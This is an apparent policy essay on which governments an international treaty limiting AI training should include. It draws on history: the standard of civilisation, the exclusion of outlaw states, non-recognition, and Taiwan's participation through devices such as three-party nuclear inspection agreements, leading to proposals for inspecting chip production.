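Japan did much more to meet the standard. Shahabuddin (2019), in *The 'Standard of Civilization' in International Law*, describes how the American consul Townsend Harris negotiated a commercial treaty there after his arrival in 1856. Harris backed his demands with points from the law of nations, which the Japanese officials hardly understood. The treaty included extraterritoriality, limits on Japan's tariffs and a one-sided most-favoured-nation clause, which gave the Americans any privilege that Japan later granted to another country. Over the next four decades Japan adopted a constitution, reformed its laws and trained international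 lawyers. Extraterritoriality ended in 1899.

Miyazaki's Oxford thesis, *Master Practitioner of International Law* (2022), argues that Japan gained its high rank through skill in using international law, since compliance alone brought only ordinary membership. During its war with China in 1894–95, Japan sank a British steamship, the *Kowshing*, and its troops carried out a massacre at Port Arthur. Both caused an outcry abroad. Two Japanese jurists, Ariga and Takahashi, then wrote defences of their country's conduct, and by the turn of the century prominent European international lawyers were ranking Japan with the Western powers. If Miyazaki is right, Japan rose partly by giving a good legal defence of its conduct, including a massacre, under a test that was supposed to reward lawful behaviour.

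Even then, Japan was not treated as a full equal. In 1895 Russia, Germany and France forced it to hand back the Liaodong Peninsula, which it had won from China. At the Paris Peace Conference of 1919, its proposal for a racial equality clause failed.

China was admitted to international diplomacy and institutions before it was treated as an equal. It opened an office for dealing with the European powers in 1861, sent its first minister to Britain in 1877, and joined the League of Nations in 1920. Yet Britain and the United States gave up their extraterritorial rights in China only in 1943, two years before China became a permanent member of the UN Security Council. Lai, in *Sovereignty and "Civilization"*, attributes part of the gap in status between China and Japan to rhetoric. Japan exploited the vague language of civilisation in its campaign for full membership, while China was slow to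 see that the language mattered. But Japan also won its wars, and Miyazaki notes that Britain had reason to treat Japan as an equal because it was worried about Russian expansion.

### Objections to the expansion story

Many later scholars doubt that the standard was ever an honest test for admission. Edward Keene, in *Beyond the Anarchical Society* (2002), argues that Europeans ran two orders at once. They tolerated one another as independent sovereigns, but elsewhere they divided up other rulers' sovereignty and claimed to be spreading civilisation. On this view, colonial rule was a normal part of how the society worked, and Europeans used outsiders' supposed shortcomings as an excuse for it.

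Shogo Suzuki's *Civilization and Empire* (2009) describes how Japan, a newcomer to international society, learned from that double standard that civilised states treated each other with restraint and coerced the rest. Japan therefore proved its credentials partly by building an empire in Asia. According to Miyazaki, the historian Douglas Howland considers the standard of civilisation rhetoric that the Western powers used to protect their privileges in Japan.

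East Asia already had its own order, centred on China, in which other rulers paid tribute to the emperor. Shahabuddin traces Japan's long dispute over its place in that order. In the seventh century Japan offended the Chinese emperor with a letter that gave its own ruler the same title, Son of Heaven, and formal relations ended in the sixteenth century when China would not accept Japan as an equal. Japan meanwhile claimed superiority over Korea on much the same principles, and in 1609 troops from the Satsuma domain subdued the Ryukyu Kingdom, now Okinawa. Japanese thinkers therefore already knew how to use a ranking of peoples when Europeans arrived with their own. This history complicates any account that blames Europeans alone, but it does not justify the European standard.

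Tim Dunne and Christian Reus-Smit, who edited *The Globalization of International Society* (2017), prefer "globalisation" to "expansion" because societies outside Europe helped to shape the rules. They also drop Bull's sharp distinction between an international system and an international society. They have some reason to, since even bitter rivals who deal with each other regularly tend to develop a few conventions, if only about the safety of envoys. The distinction is still useful for an AI regime in one respect, because a state can share a convention about envoys while rejecting any rule on training runs.

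English School scholars are still arguing about colonialism. In *The English School and Global IR*, Costa Buranelli and Taeuber (2021) call for a fuller account of the violence in which today's international society began, and relay the complaint that its historians show non-Europeans as passive applicants. Basu Mellish's doctoral thesis, *An English School Analysis of Colonialism* (2026), gives a large role to colonial companies. Firms such as the East India Company, whose interests differed from those of their home governments, often handled the first dealings between Europeans and other societies, so there is precedent for private companies shaping the terms of an international society.

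Basu Mellish also describes how the former colonies changed the rules of entry. In 1960, the UN General Assembly declared in Resolution 1514 that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparedness should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence. The resolution rejected the old standard almost point by point. A few years later, several of the same governments were wary of the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they saw it as another unequal treaty.

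A government asked to accept a cap on AI training will probably be reminded of the old standard of civilisation, especially if the states proposing the cap already have the most powerful models. Its officials could make this comparison in good faith. Buzan describes a live debate over whether human rights, democracy and capitalism are becoming a new standard of civilisation that richer states apply through the conditions they attach to their dealings with others.

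### Outlaws and pariahs

Besides refusing entry to outsiders, governments also push out, or keep at a distance, states whose statehood nobody doubts. (Disputes over who represents a country, such as the one over China's UN seat before 1971, are a different problem.) In *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004), the international lawyer Gerry Simpson finds that formal equality between states has coexisted since 1815 with legal privileges for the great powers and reduced rights for states that the others regard as criminal, uncivilised or undemocratic. He calls the tendency to reduce these states' rights anti-pluralism.

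Article 4 of the UN Charter opens membership to "peace-loving states" that accept the Charter's obligations and are able and willing to carry them out. The International Court of Justice advised in 1948 that members may not add conditions of their own when they vote on an applicant. At San Francisco in 1945, however, the founders approved a statement meant to exclude Franco's Spain. It barred governments that had come to power with Axis military help. Spain joined in 1955, while Franco was still in power.

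Soviet Russia gave other governments both sorts of reason to exclude it. After the revolution of 1917 it acted against other states by repudiating the tsar's foreign debts, seizing foreign property and, from 1919, running an organisation to promote revolution abroad. Many governments also abhorred communism itself. Several sent troops to Russia during its civil war, and the victors of the First World War did not invite the Bolsheviks to the peace conference in Paris.

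Practical needs led European governments to deal with Soviet Russia long before they fully accepted it. Britain signed a trade agreement with Moscow in 1921 in which each promised not to spread hostile propaganda against the other. In 1922 Soviet delegates attended a health conference in Warsaw on the typhus epidemic, which was spreading westward from Russia. Typhus put Europe and Soviet Russia in one system, whatever their governments thought of each other, and doctors had to respond to it before the governments agreed on property rights.

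The League of Nations admitted the Soviet Union in September 1934, by 39 votes to 3. The Soviet government was no less dictatorial than before, but Hitler had come to power, Germany and Japan had announced they were leaving the League, and Moscow now wanted allies against them. The League expelled the Soviet Union in December 1939 for attacking Finland. This was the easiest decision about Soviet membership to justify, since the League existed to prevent such attacks. But it came too late to matter, and Finland had to give up territory the following March.

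South Africa was a founding member of the UN and never lost its membership. In October 1974, a proposal to expel it over apartheid won ten votes in the Security Council, but Britain, France and the United States vetoed it. Every delegation to the General Assembly must present credentials, which normally prove only that its own government sent it. The Assembly rejected South Africa's, and in November the Assembly's president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika of Algeria, ruled that the delegation could therefore take no part in the session. Members upheld his ruling by 91 votes to 22. South Africa did not return to the Assembly until 1994, after its first democratic elections.

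The legal basis was doubtful, because the Charter requires a recommendation from the Security Council for suspension. The moral basis was strong, though, because apartheid directly breached the pledge that South Africa, like all UN members, had made on joining to promote human rights without distinction as to race. The objection therefore went beyond dislike of its form of government.

The same logic fitted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) less well. In 1977 its board gave South Africa's seat to Egypt, and in 1979 its general conference rejected South Africa's credentials. South Africa was secretly building nuclear weapons at the time. It eventually had six, with fuel from an enrichment plant that IAEA inspectors could not visit. It remained a member, and nothing suggests that a board seat would have stopped the programme, which was already under way. The weapons threatened its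 neighbours regardless of how the agency treated its diplomats. South Africa dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and let inspectors in. President de Klerk later told parliament that the weapons had become an obstacle to the country's international relations, so isolation may eventually have done some good.

### Conduct or character

These cases suggest asking whether any proposed condition of membership concerns the conduct that the regime regulates or the kind of state that wants to join. The League expelled the Soviet Union for its conduct, whereas the ban on Franco's Spain concerned the kind of state it was. Gong's five tests mixed the two, since a government that tortures foreign merchants has wronged another state's citizens, while its marriage customs are irrelevant to a trade treaty.

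Conditions about conduct are practical because an applicant can meet them without changing what kind of country it is, and inspectors or judges can check whether it has met them. Conditions about character tend to be vague, and existing members apply them differently to friends and enemies, as the Ottomans' early admission suggests. Some likely conditions for joining a limit on AI training divide between these two types as follows.

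| Condition | Conduct or character | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Let inspectors into large data centres | Conduct | Others can check the limit itself |
| Pass a law that binds domestic developers | Conduct | The treaty reaches companies only through national law |
| Protect people who report forbidden training | Conduct | Whistleblowers may reveal runs too small for inspectors to find |
| Stop the smuggling of AI chips | Conduct | Smuggled chips could supply a secret cluster |
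| Be an "aligned partner" of the founders | Character | Depends on foreign policy in general |
| Share democratic values | Character | Concerns how a government holds power |

Whether requiring members to respect human rights is a test of their character depends on what the regime is for. In a treaty on training compute, it would be. The Council of Europe's AI convention exists to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from harmful uses of AI, so there the requirement is part of the treaty's subject.

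"Democratic values" is also vague, as the old standard was. In 2019 the G20 adopted AI principles, drawn from those of the OECD, under which developers and users of AI should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". China and Saudi Arabia, both G20 members, accepted that text. A condition they can meet by endorsing a sentence keeps nobody out. If the members tighten it, somebody has to judge whose elections are fair enough, and a country's rivals will be among the judges.

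There is still a serious case for such conditions, because a closed state can cheat more easily. The Soviet Union was one of the three depositaries of the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans germ weapons, and ran a huge secret programme in breach of it for nearly two decades. Foreign governments learned its true size mainly from scientists who defected. A programme employing tens of thousands of people would be harder to hide in a country with a free press, independent courts and an opposition that wants to embarrass the government. On this argument, democracy is evidence about a state's future conduct, and a regime should not ignore it. The argument is stronger for AI, because better algorithms could make forbidden projects small enough to escape a count of chips.

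The weakness of the argument is that the germ-weapons treaty had no inspectors. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 did, and under it the same Soviet state destroyed more than 1,800 missiles while Americans watched. Two treaties cannot settle the matter, and missiles are much easier to count than cultures in a laboratory or code on a server. But the comparison suggests asking directly for the features of democracy that would expose cheating. A treaty could require protected channels for whistleblowers and private interviews with researchers. An autocracy might refuse, and it would then be excluded for refusing rather than for its form of government. It might also agree and then intimidate the researchers, which gives members a reason to demand more physical inspection where people cannot speak freely.

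Admitting only democracies to a halt on superintelligence looks like a mistake. It would exclude China, whose chips and laboratories are the most important to cover after those of the United States, and it would confirm the suspicion in many former colonies that the rules are a new standard of civilisation.

The balance is different for a joint project to build AGI, such as the one Forethought proposes. Its members would control a technology that could help a government permanently escape elections and courts, so how they hold power at home is directly relevant to what they might do with the technology. Even then, screening countries only when they apply would not be enough, because MacAskill's worry includes the United States, a founder, becoming a dictatorship after the project has begun. A condition meant to prevent that would have to apply to founders as well as applicants, and continue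 to apply after they joined.

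## Bringing in governments that others do not recognise

Most treaties would still be closed to Taiwan even if it opened every chip factory on the island to inspectors, passed laws that bind its companies and stopped all smuggling. The obstacle is recognition, one government's acceptance that another entity is a state, or that a particular regime is that state's government.

A dispute over who governs a state disrupts a treaty less than a dispute over whether a territory is a state. When the Taliban took Kabul in 2021, other governments continued to treat Afghanistan as a state but did not recognise the Taliban as its government. Russia became the first to recognise them, in 2025. Afghanistan's treaties still bind it, because a treaty binds the state regardless of who governs it. Kosovo is a harder case because Serbia regards it as a Serbian province, and on that view Kosovo has no power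 to accept a treaty.

Taiwan has been both kinds of case. After the Chinese civil war, governments in Beijing and Taipei both claimed to represent China, and other states had to choose which to recognise. Nearly all have since chosen Beijing, and the remaining dispute is over Taiwan's status.

### Whether recognition makes a state

Under the **declaratory** theory, a state exists once it meets certain factual criteria, and recognition only acknowledges that it exists. The usual criteria, from the Montevideo Convention of 1933, a treaty among countries in the Americas, are a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to deal with other states. Under the **constitutive** theory, an entity becomes a state in law only when other states recognise it.

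Under the constitutive theory, an entity that only half the world recognises both is and is not a state. The theory also seems to imply that unrecognised regimes are not bound by international law, including the ban on attacking their neighbours. Most international lawyers therefore prefer the declaratory theory.

A 1923 arbitration supports the same conclusion for governments. Federico Tinoco seized power in Costa Rica in 1917, and Britain never recognised his regime. After he fell, Britain still relied on deals he had made with British companies. The arbitrator, US Chief Justice William Howard Taft, accepted that a government in actual control can bind its country whether or not other states recognise it, but he rejected the British claims on other grounds.

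Taiwan meets the Montevideo criteria for statehood more easily than several UN members. It has 23 million people, an elected government and its own army. But James Crawford, an Australian jurist who wrote a standard work on the creation of states, argued that Taiwan was not a state because its government had never unambiguously claimed to be one separate from China. That argument has weakened. In November 2026 a Taiwanese foreign ministry official called the "Republic of China, Taiwan" a sovereign and independent democracy, according to *美選之後 外交部：拓展維繫友台力量 把握時間推動避免雙重課稅* (2026), on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. However, Taiwan's constitution dates from when the Republic of China governed the mainland.

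Drafters do not have to settle the theory of recognition, because recognition is largely a matter of intention. Governments can join the same treaty without recognising each other if they make clear that they do not intend recognition. The United States and the People's Republic of China both signed the 1962 declaration on the neutrality of Laos, 17 years before they established diplomatic relations. Several Arab states have joined treaties to which Israel is a party with a note that this does not amount to recognising Israel.

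### When the law forbids recognition

Recognition is usually a political choice. The main exception is that states must not recognise as lawful a situation created by a grave breach of international law, such as conquest.

The practice of non-recognition began with Manchukuo, the puppet state that Japan set up in 1932 after its army seized Manchuria from China. The US Secretary of State, Henry Stimson, announced that the United States would not recognise any arrangement brought about by breaking the 1928 treaty against war, and the League of Nations took the same position. This denied Japan's conquest legitimacy, but Manchukuo lasted until the Soviet army arrived in 1945.

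Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, had a stronger case under the Montevideo tests. Its white-minority government declared independence from Britain in November 1965 and controlled the country. The next day, the UN Security Council told states not to recognise the government because it denied the black majority any say, and no state ever formally recognised it. South Africa and Portugal continued to trade with it, and the regime lasted 14 years.

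The fullest account of what non-recognition requires is the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on Namibia, *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971). South Africa had governed the territory under a League of Nations mandate and refused to leave after the UN General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966. The Court found that UN members could not make treaties with South Africa that covered Namibia, send consuls there, or enter economic dealings that would entrench South African control. States outside the UN that had such dealings could not expect UN members to accept the results.

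The Court also made an exception so that non-recognition should not deprive the people of Namibia of the benefits of international cooperation. South African officials' registrations of births, deaths and marriages remained valid, and humanitarian treaties could continue to apply where the population would suffer without them.

If a large data centre stood on territory that another state had seized, a safety inspection would protect the people living there as well as everyone else, so the Namibia exception would arguably cover it. Relying on a certificate from the occupying authorities would be riskier. In 1994 the European Court of Justice ruled that EU countries could not accept plant-health certificates from officials in northern Cyprus, which only Turkey recognises as a state. The court rejected the comparison with Namibia, partly because an importing country has to be able to follow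 up problems with the officials who issued the certificate.

Inspectors should therefore check such a site themselves. The IAEA did so in September 2022, when it stationed experts at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. Russian forces held the plant, but the agency continued to treat it as Ukrainian.

None of these prohibitions covers Taiwan. No UN body has declared its government unlawful, and other states withhold recognition because they want relations with Beijing. They are legally free to trade with Taiwan, inspect its factories and sign agreements with its representatives, but the risk of retaliation from Beijing deters them.

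### What keeping Beijing out achieved

Many governments once did not recognise the People's Republic of China. From 1949 to 1971 the Republic of China, which by then governed little more than Taiwan, held China's seat at the UN, and in 1970 it ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in China's name. The ratification did not restrain the government in Beijing, which had tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. Beijing joined the IAEA only in 1984 and the treaty only in 1992. In the meantime, it tested weapons in the atmosphere until 1980, 17 years after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had agreed to stop, and it sold nuclear materials abroad without requiring buyers to accept inspectors.

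Exclusion alone does not explain why China built the bomb. Mao's government decided to build one in 1955, after American nuclear threats. Beijing could have joined the 1963 ban on atmospheric tests but denounced it as a fraud. France had a permanent seat on the Security Council throughout and belonged to the IAEA from the start. It still tested a weapon in 1960, stayed out of the test ban and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the same year as China.

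The damage from exclusion was narrower. For two decades the rest of the world had few regular channels to China's nuclear-armed government and no agreed rules on its nuclear exports. When China joined the IAEA, it promised to require inspections on those exports. Its record afterwards was mixed, but other governments at least had a promise to hold it to. An AI regime without China would start from a worse position, because China in 1964 was a poor country with one nuclear device and is now one of the two leading AI powers.

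So Beijing has to be inside, and Beijing's usual condition is that Taiwan stay outside, or come in under a name that concedes nothing.

### Resolution 2758 and what it leaves open

In October 1971 the UN General Assembly passed Resolution 2758, which recognised Beijing's representatives as the only legitimate representatives of China at the UN. The resolution expelled "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek", the president in Taipei, but did not mention Taiwan.

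Beijing argues that the resolution also gave it the right to represent Taiwan, and cites the resolution to oppose Taiwanese participation, even as an observer. The United States rejects this reading. A Congressional Research Service briefing, *Taiwan and the International Community* (2025), quotes a State Department spokesperson who said in March 2025 that the resolution "does not preclude Taiwan's meaningful participation" in the UN system. Since 2024, parliaments in Australia, Britain, Canada, the Netherlands and elsewhere have passed motions against Beijing's reading.

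The Americans have the better case on the wording alone, since the 1971 resolution decided who represents China without deciding what territory belongs to it. But UN officials have long treated Taiwan as a province of China, so a treaty that left membership decisions to the UN would in practice follow Beijing's reading.

Taiwan's record in other bodies suggests that full membership is harder to take away than observer or guest status. Taiwan attended the World Health Organization's annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, then Beijing objected and the invitations stopped. It attended the International Civil Aviation Organization's assembly once, in 2013, as a guest. In 2023 the Central American Parliament expelled it after 24 years as a permanent observer and invited Beijing instead. Yet, as the Congressional Research Service notes, it is still a full member of the World Trade Organization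 (WTO), the Asian Development Bank and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), under names such as "Chinese Taipei". This comparison slightly overstates the security of membership, because Taiwan joined all three when Beijing was weaker or more relaxed, and might not be admitted today.

### A guest in the chip coalition

Taiwan is not a full participant in Pax Silica, the American initiative to protect AI supply chains, even though the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) calls it perhaps the most indispensable American partner in AI and chips. At the initiative's first summit in December 2025, the State Department credited Taiwan with "guest contributions", alongside Canada, the EU and the OECD. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, explained that Washington did not want to duplicate the talks it already held with Taipei, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan made 'essential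 contributions' at Pax Silica summit* (2025). He also asked for room for "sensitive conversations" between the two.

Those conversations produced a joint statement on 27 January 2026, in which Taiwan endorsed the principles of the Pax Silica Declaration without signing the declaration. The American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO), which handle relations in place of embassies, signed the statement, so neither government signed in its own name. Helberg and Taiwan's economy minister watched the signing, according to *Taiwan and US Announce Moves To Boost Supply Chain Security*, a note by the consultancy BowerGroupAsia. Taiwan's Office of the President said the two sides would then prepare working groups.

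Taiwan's status had not changed by late November. In June it sent a deputy digital minister to the second Pax Silica summit, still as a non-signatory, according to 聯合新聞網's *矽盛世峰會 美副國務卿：確保可信賴夥伴掌握AI科技*. Nine others signed the Pax Silica Declaration that week, including the EU, which is not a state either, and Kazakhstan, which helped found China's World AI Cooperation Organization a month later. The declaration is evidently open to non-states and to friends of China, so Beijing's objections are the most likely reason Taiwan did not sign. Taiwan was also not among the ten countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration in November.

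Four days after that signing, Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. China's state news agency reported that Trump said the United States "does not support" Taiwan independence, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). American presidents have used that phrase since the 1990s, and Beijing would prefer "opposes", so the phrase alone does not signal a new policy. Taiwan's foreign ministry said on 24 November that Washington had told it that nothing had changed. But a government in Taipei deciding whether to admit inspectors would want more protection than such an assurance.

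Forethought's plan for a joint AGI project shows how the same pressure affects people who design institutions from scratch. Four of the project's founders are included because of their role in the chip supply chain. Taiwan has the strongest claim on that basis, but Forethought leaves it out to make China more likely to join. Taiwan would therefore lack the founders' access to switches that can shut down the project's data centres, and would have no vote on major decisions, which need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

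The draft then invites China and "Chinese Taipei" to join later, under a clause open to all "economic areas". The name is a sensible choice because Beijing already accepts it at the WTO. But the draft gives votes only to countries, and it does not say whether Chinese Taipei counts as one. TSMC could buy a stake but would not get a vote. The plan therefore asks Taiwan to support a monopoly over which it might have no say, and nobody has tested whether this would make China more likely to join.

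### Ways to admit a government without recognising it

For decades, diplomats have used wording that avoids disputes like this one. Their main devices are listed below, from those that imply the least recognition to those that imply the most.

| Device | How it treats the entity | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel undertakings through private bodies | As no kind of public authority | US–Taiwan joint statement, 2026 |
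| Three-party inspection agreement | As the authority in control of certain sites | Nuclear inspections in Taiwan after it left the IAEA |
| "Fishing entity" | As a participant in a commission, but not a party to the treaty | Pacific tuna |
| "Separate customs territory" | As a full member that need not be a state | Taiwan in the WTO, 2002 |
| Several depositaries | As a state, in the eyes of some parties | East Germany and the test ban, 1963 |
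| "Vienna" clause | As a state, once a UN agency has admitted it | East Germany, 1972 |
| "All states" clause | As a state | The UN's refusal of Taiwan, 2007 |

**Private bodies.** AIT is legally a private American corporation, though the US government funds and directs it. It can make substantive agreements with TECRO, such as their 2013 pact on civil nuclear cooperation. Beijing and Taipei have used the same method with each other. In 2011 two nominally private associations, one from each side, signed an agreement on nuclear safety.

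This arrangement secures real cooperation without requiring anyone to change their position on statehood. It fails when political relations worsen, because no treaty obliges either side to stay in contact. Beijing broke off contact between the two associations in 2016, after Taiwan elected a president who would not endorse Beijing's formula on "one China".

Taiwan has also made commitments on its own. In 2009 it ratified the two main UN human-rights covenants, but the UN would not accept the ratification documents. Taiwan wrote the covenants into domestic law anyway and later invited foreign experts to Taipei to review its record. A law of that kind binds companies, which many treaties do not, but a later parliament can repeal it without breaching a treaty.

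**A three-party inspection agreement.** Under a 1955 agreement, the United States supplied Taiwan with nuclear equipment and fuel and could check that they were used only for peaceful purposes. In 1964 the two governments and the IAEA signed an agreement that brought in the agency's inspectors. On 6 December 1971, six weeks after Resolution 2758, the three signed a replacement that kept the inspections going. Three days later the IAEA's board recognised Beijing as the representative of China, which ended Taipei's membership. The inspections continued, and the agency now treats its dealings with Taiwan as non-governmental.

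Under the terms in the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972), the agency keeps an inventory of American-supplied equipment, materials and facilities in Taiwan. While an item is on the inventory, the American right to inspect it is suspended. If the agency can no longer ensure that the item serves no military purpose, the item comes off the inventory automatically and the United States regains its right to inspect it. Plutonium made in a listed reactor is subject to inspection as soon as it is produced. Any party can end the agreement with six months' notice, but inspections of that plutonium continue until the agency releases it.

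In 1998 Taiwan agreed, through an exchange of letters with the IAEA, to the more intrusive inspections of the agency's model Additional Protocol. It did so earlier than most IAEA members, according to Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission's *IAEA* (2025).

Inspections alone did not stop Taiwan from pursuing a bomb, however. Taiwan's military ran a secret weapons programme, and American pressure ended its work on extracting plutonium in the 1970s. In 1988 a senior nuclear scientist who had been a CIA informant defected, and Washington made Taiwan close the research reactor central to the programme. The inspections gave Washington information and a legal basis for complaint, but Taiwan gave way because it depended on the United States for fuel and defence.

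Only states and a few self-governing territories can join the 2000 convention on tuna and similar fish in the western and central Pacific. But an annex lets a "fishing entity" take part in decisions of the convention's commission once it agrees in writing to follow the convention's rules. Taiwan takes part this way, under the name Chinese Taipei, alongside China.

A commission can also punish an entity of this kind. In 2005 the commission for Atlantic tuna cut Taiwan's bigeye quota by more than two-thirds because its fleet had broken the rules. But other members can still treat such an entity differently. Under the Pacific commission's rules for boarding ships at sea, Taiwan and another member can inspect each other's vessels only if that member has notified the commission that it agrees. An AI regime that copied this rule would let China opt out of the most important part of dealing with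 Taiwan, which is mutual inspection.

The WTO admits any state or "separate customs territory" with full control over its own foreign trade. Taiwan has that control, so it could join without members having to decide whether it is a state. It joined on 1 January 2002, three weeks after China, under an understanding that China would enter first. It can vote, bring complaints against other members and face complaints itself.

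An AI treaty could define a similar category, such as a territory with full control over its chip production. Forethought's "economic areas" are close to this. The United States would have reason to support such a category, since American law makes it policy to seek Taiwan's membership in organisations that do not require statehood. But Beijing might refuse to sit as an equal member with Taiwan in a body that limits dangerous AI, because such limits look like arms control, whereas tariffs are ordinary business that even a province might manage.

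A treaty can have several depositaries, so that a government can join through one that recognises it. A depositary is the government or organisation that keeps a treaty's official documents and receives new members' instruments. The 1963 test ban treaty had three: the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. East Germany signed in Moscow, so the United States, which did not recognise East Germany, could say that it had accepted nothing from it. The government in Taipei signed in Washington, which let the Soviet Union take the same position on Taipei's signature.

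This device gets a binding promise from both sides of a dispute, and it worked well for a treaty without inspectors or regular meetings. If a treaty has inspectors, someone must decide which government's officials will admit them. The device can also leave a treaty with no agreed list of members. When the People's Republic of China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, it declared Taiwan's earlier ratification void, but the United States continued to regard Taiwan as bound.

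**Accession clauses.** The "Vienna" clause opens a treaty to members of the UN and its specialised agencies, plus any other state the General Assembly invites. This spares the depositary from judging who is a state. The clause kept East Germany out of many treaties until UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, admitted it in 1972. The clause also excludes Taiwan, because Beijing can mobilise a majority in all of those bodies.

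If a treaty is open to "all states", somebody still has to decide what counts as a state. When the UN Secretary-General is the depositary, he follows the General Assembly on this question. The UN convention on discrimination against women is open to all states, but in 2007 the Secretary-General's office returned Taiwan's accession, citing General Assembly Resolution 2758. An "all states" clause gives an entity that joins more recognition than any other device discussed here, so it is the least likely to let Taiwan in.

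### Inspecting chip production in Taiwan

A regime that tracks AI chips needs inspectors inside Taiwan's factories and packaging plants to count the chips they produce. This can work without giving Taiwan a vote in the regime, provided that the inspectors have a right of entry, TSMC is legally required to cooperate, and the arrangement can continue through a dispute with Beijing.

The three-party agreement fits best because it concerns sites rather than membership and has the strongest evidence behind it. The IAEA had been inspecting in Taiwan for years when China joined the agency in 1984, and the inspections continued. Representative offices could sign a new version, as AIT and TECRO did in January, and a Taiwanese law could bind the companies. But several of the old terms would have to change.

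The most important change is to the third party. The Netherlands should at least be added as a fourth, and would be better as the third in place of the United States. In 1971 the United States wanted to keep Taiwan from misusing American supplies. But TSMC's biggest customers for AI chips are American, so the US government would be best placed to benefit from an undercount. If the inspectorate failed and the right of inspection passed back to the United States, China would have no reason to believe the figures. The Netherlands licenses exports of the machines that print the finest circuits, and could make exports of new machines and spare parts conditional on inspectors' continued access. It is uncertain whether the Dutch government would accept that role and the Chinese anger that might follow.

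Six months' notice is also too short. A US president could give up the inspections in a trade deal, or Taipei could end them in a crisis, and a factory could make many chips before anyone replaced the inspections. Several years' notice would be safer. The rule on plutonium is worth copying almost exactly, so that chips made under the agreement stay subject to tracking after it ends.

The text should also require inspections to continue regardless of who controls the site. If China took Taiwan by force, many governments would conclude that they must not recognise the result, and the inspectorate would face the problem the IAEA faced at Zaporizhzhia. If the text already said that inspectors may stay without accepting anyone's claim to the territory, governments would not have to argue about it during the crisis.

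China would want its own nationals on the inspection teams, and Taiwan would fear that they were there to steal TSMC's methods. A host can normally refuse individual inspectors, and Taiwan would surely refuse the Chinese ones. Cameras, sealed counters and inspectors from countries that both sides can tolerate would be a workable substitute, particularly if China wanted the same protection in its own factories.

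Taipei's consent is harder to get than this discussion may suggest. Many Taiwanese regard the chip industry as a "silicon shield", believing that the United States will defend the island because it cannot do without Taiwanese chips. A regime that limits AI training would reduce demand for chips, the island's most valuable product, and might weaken the shield. In return, Taiwan could reasonably ask for a seat on the technical committee that writes the inspection rules, with a status like that of a fishing entity. The seat is worth offering, but inspections should not be delayed if Beijing refuses to accept it.

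Beijing would probably accept inspections in Taiwan if Taiwan had no seat. It has more to fear than anyone from uncounted chips going to American data centres, and the form of the agreement would let it say that Taiwan had not joined anything. If Beijing objected to that too, the remaining option would be a contract between the inspectorate and TSMC, backed by Dutch conditions on the machines. The contract would let inspectors into TSMC's plants, but it would not bind Taiwan's government, which could order them out.

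## Choosing which states must join, and the rules for entry and exit

Inspectors need access to Taiwan's chip factories even if Taiwan never becomes a party. Drafters can work out which other governments they need in the same practical way, by starting from the harm and working backwards:

1. Name the harm that the treaty should prevent.
2. List everyone who could cause it during the treaty's life, including those who could not do so today.
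3. List who controls the things they would need.
4. Require the states with power over either group, and let the rest join when they like.

The final list should be short, because a government that knows the treaty cannot start without it can ask a high price for joining.

The second step depends on how long the treaty will last. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes an initial five years, while Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades. At the pace of algorithmic progress Scher and colleagues assume, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 240-fold in five years and 59,000-fold in ten. The drafters of a five-year treaty could concentrate on governments that already have large clusters or are buying them. For a thirty-year treaty, nobody could name in advance everyone who would become capable of causing the harm, so a long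 treaty also has to slow research, as the MIRI draft tries to do.

The list of states that must join changes if the worry is criminals who use AI to break into computers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page from a research group that measures AI progress, describes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. No treaty can list everyone who could pay that much, so the governments that matter are those that could stop companies from releasing such models, which today means China and the United States above all.

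### Developers and their followers

The list of states that must join a superintelligence regime is short for now. In the table that Epoch AI published in late May 2026, the leading models came from the American companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one number. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scored 152, just ahead of models from Alibaba and Z.ai.

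Computing power is concentrated in the same two countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found about 75% of the capacity in its dataset in the United States and 15% in China. The paper estimates that the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world total, and Gulf states have ordered many chips since, so these shares are rough.

Followers are only months behind the leaders. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. In October it put the gap in cyber skills at six to seven months. The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into about eight.

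Followers might not keep this pace after the leaders stopped, because part of their speed comes from the leaders, whose methods they copy and whose models' answers they can train on. A follower that downloads a model also needs a large cluster to train a better one. But a lag of months is consistent with the MIRI draft's estimate of how little time an American halt alone would gain.

Over five years, the most likely newcomers are states with money and large chip orders, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and states with capable companies, such as France, Britain, Japan and South Korea. Requiring all of them to join would make the treaty very hard to start. But most of them depend on chips that others make, so the third step of the procedure can shorten the list of required members.

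### The chip supply chain as a list of states

To the chip firms that MIRI names, the table below adds a German and a Japanese supplier and, for each step, the nearest substitute.

| Step | Main firms | Where they are based | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States | Huawei in China |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | Samsung, Intel; SMIC in China, with older machines |
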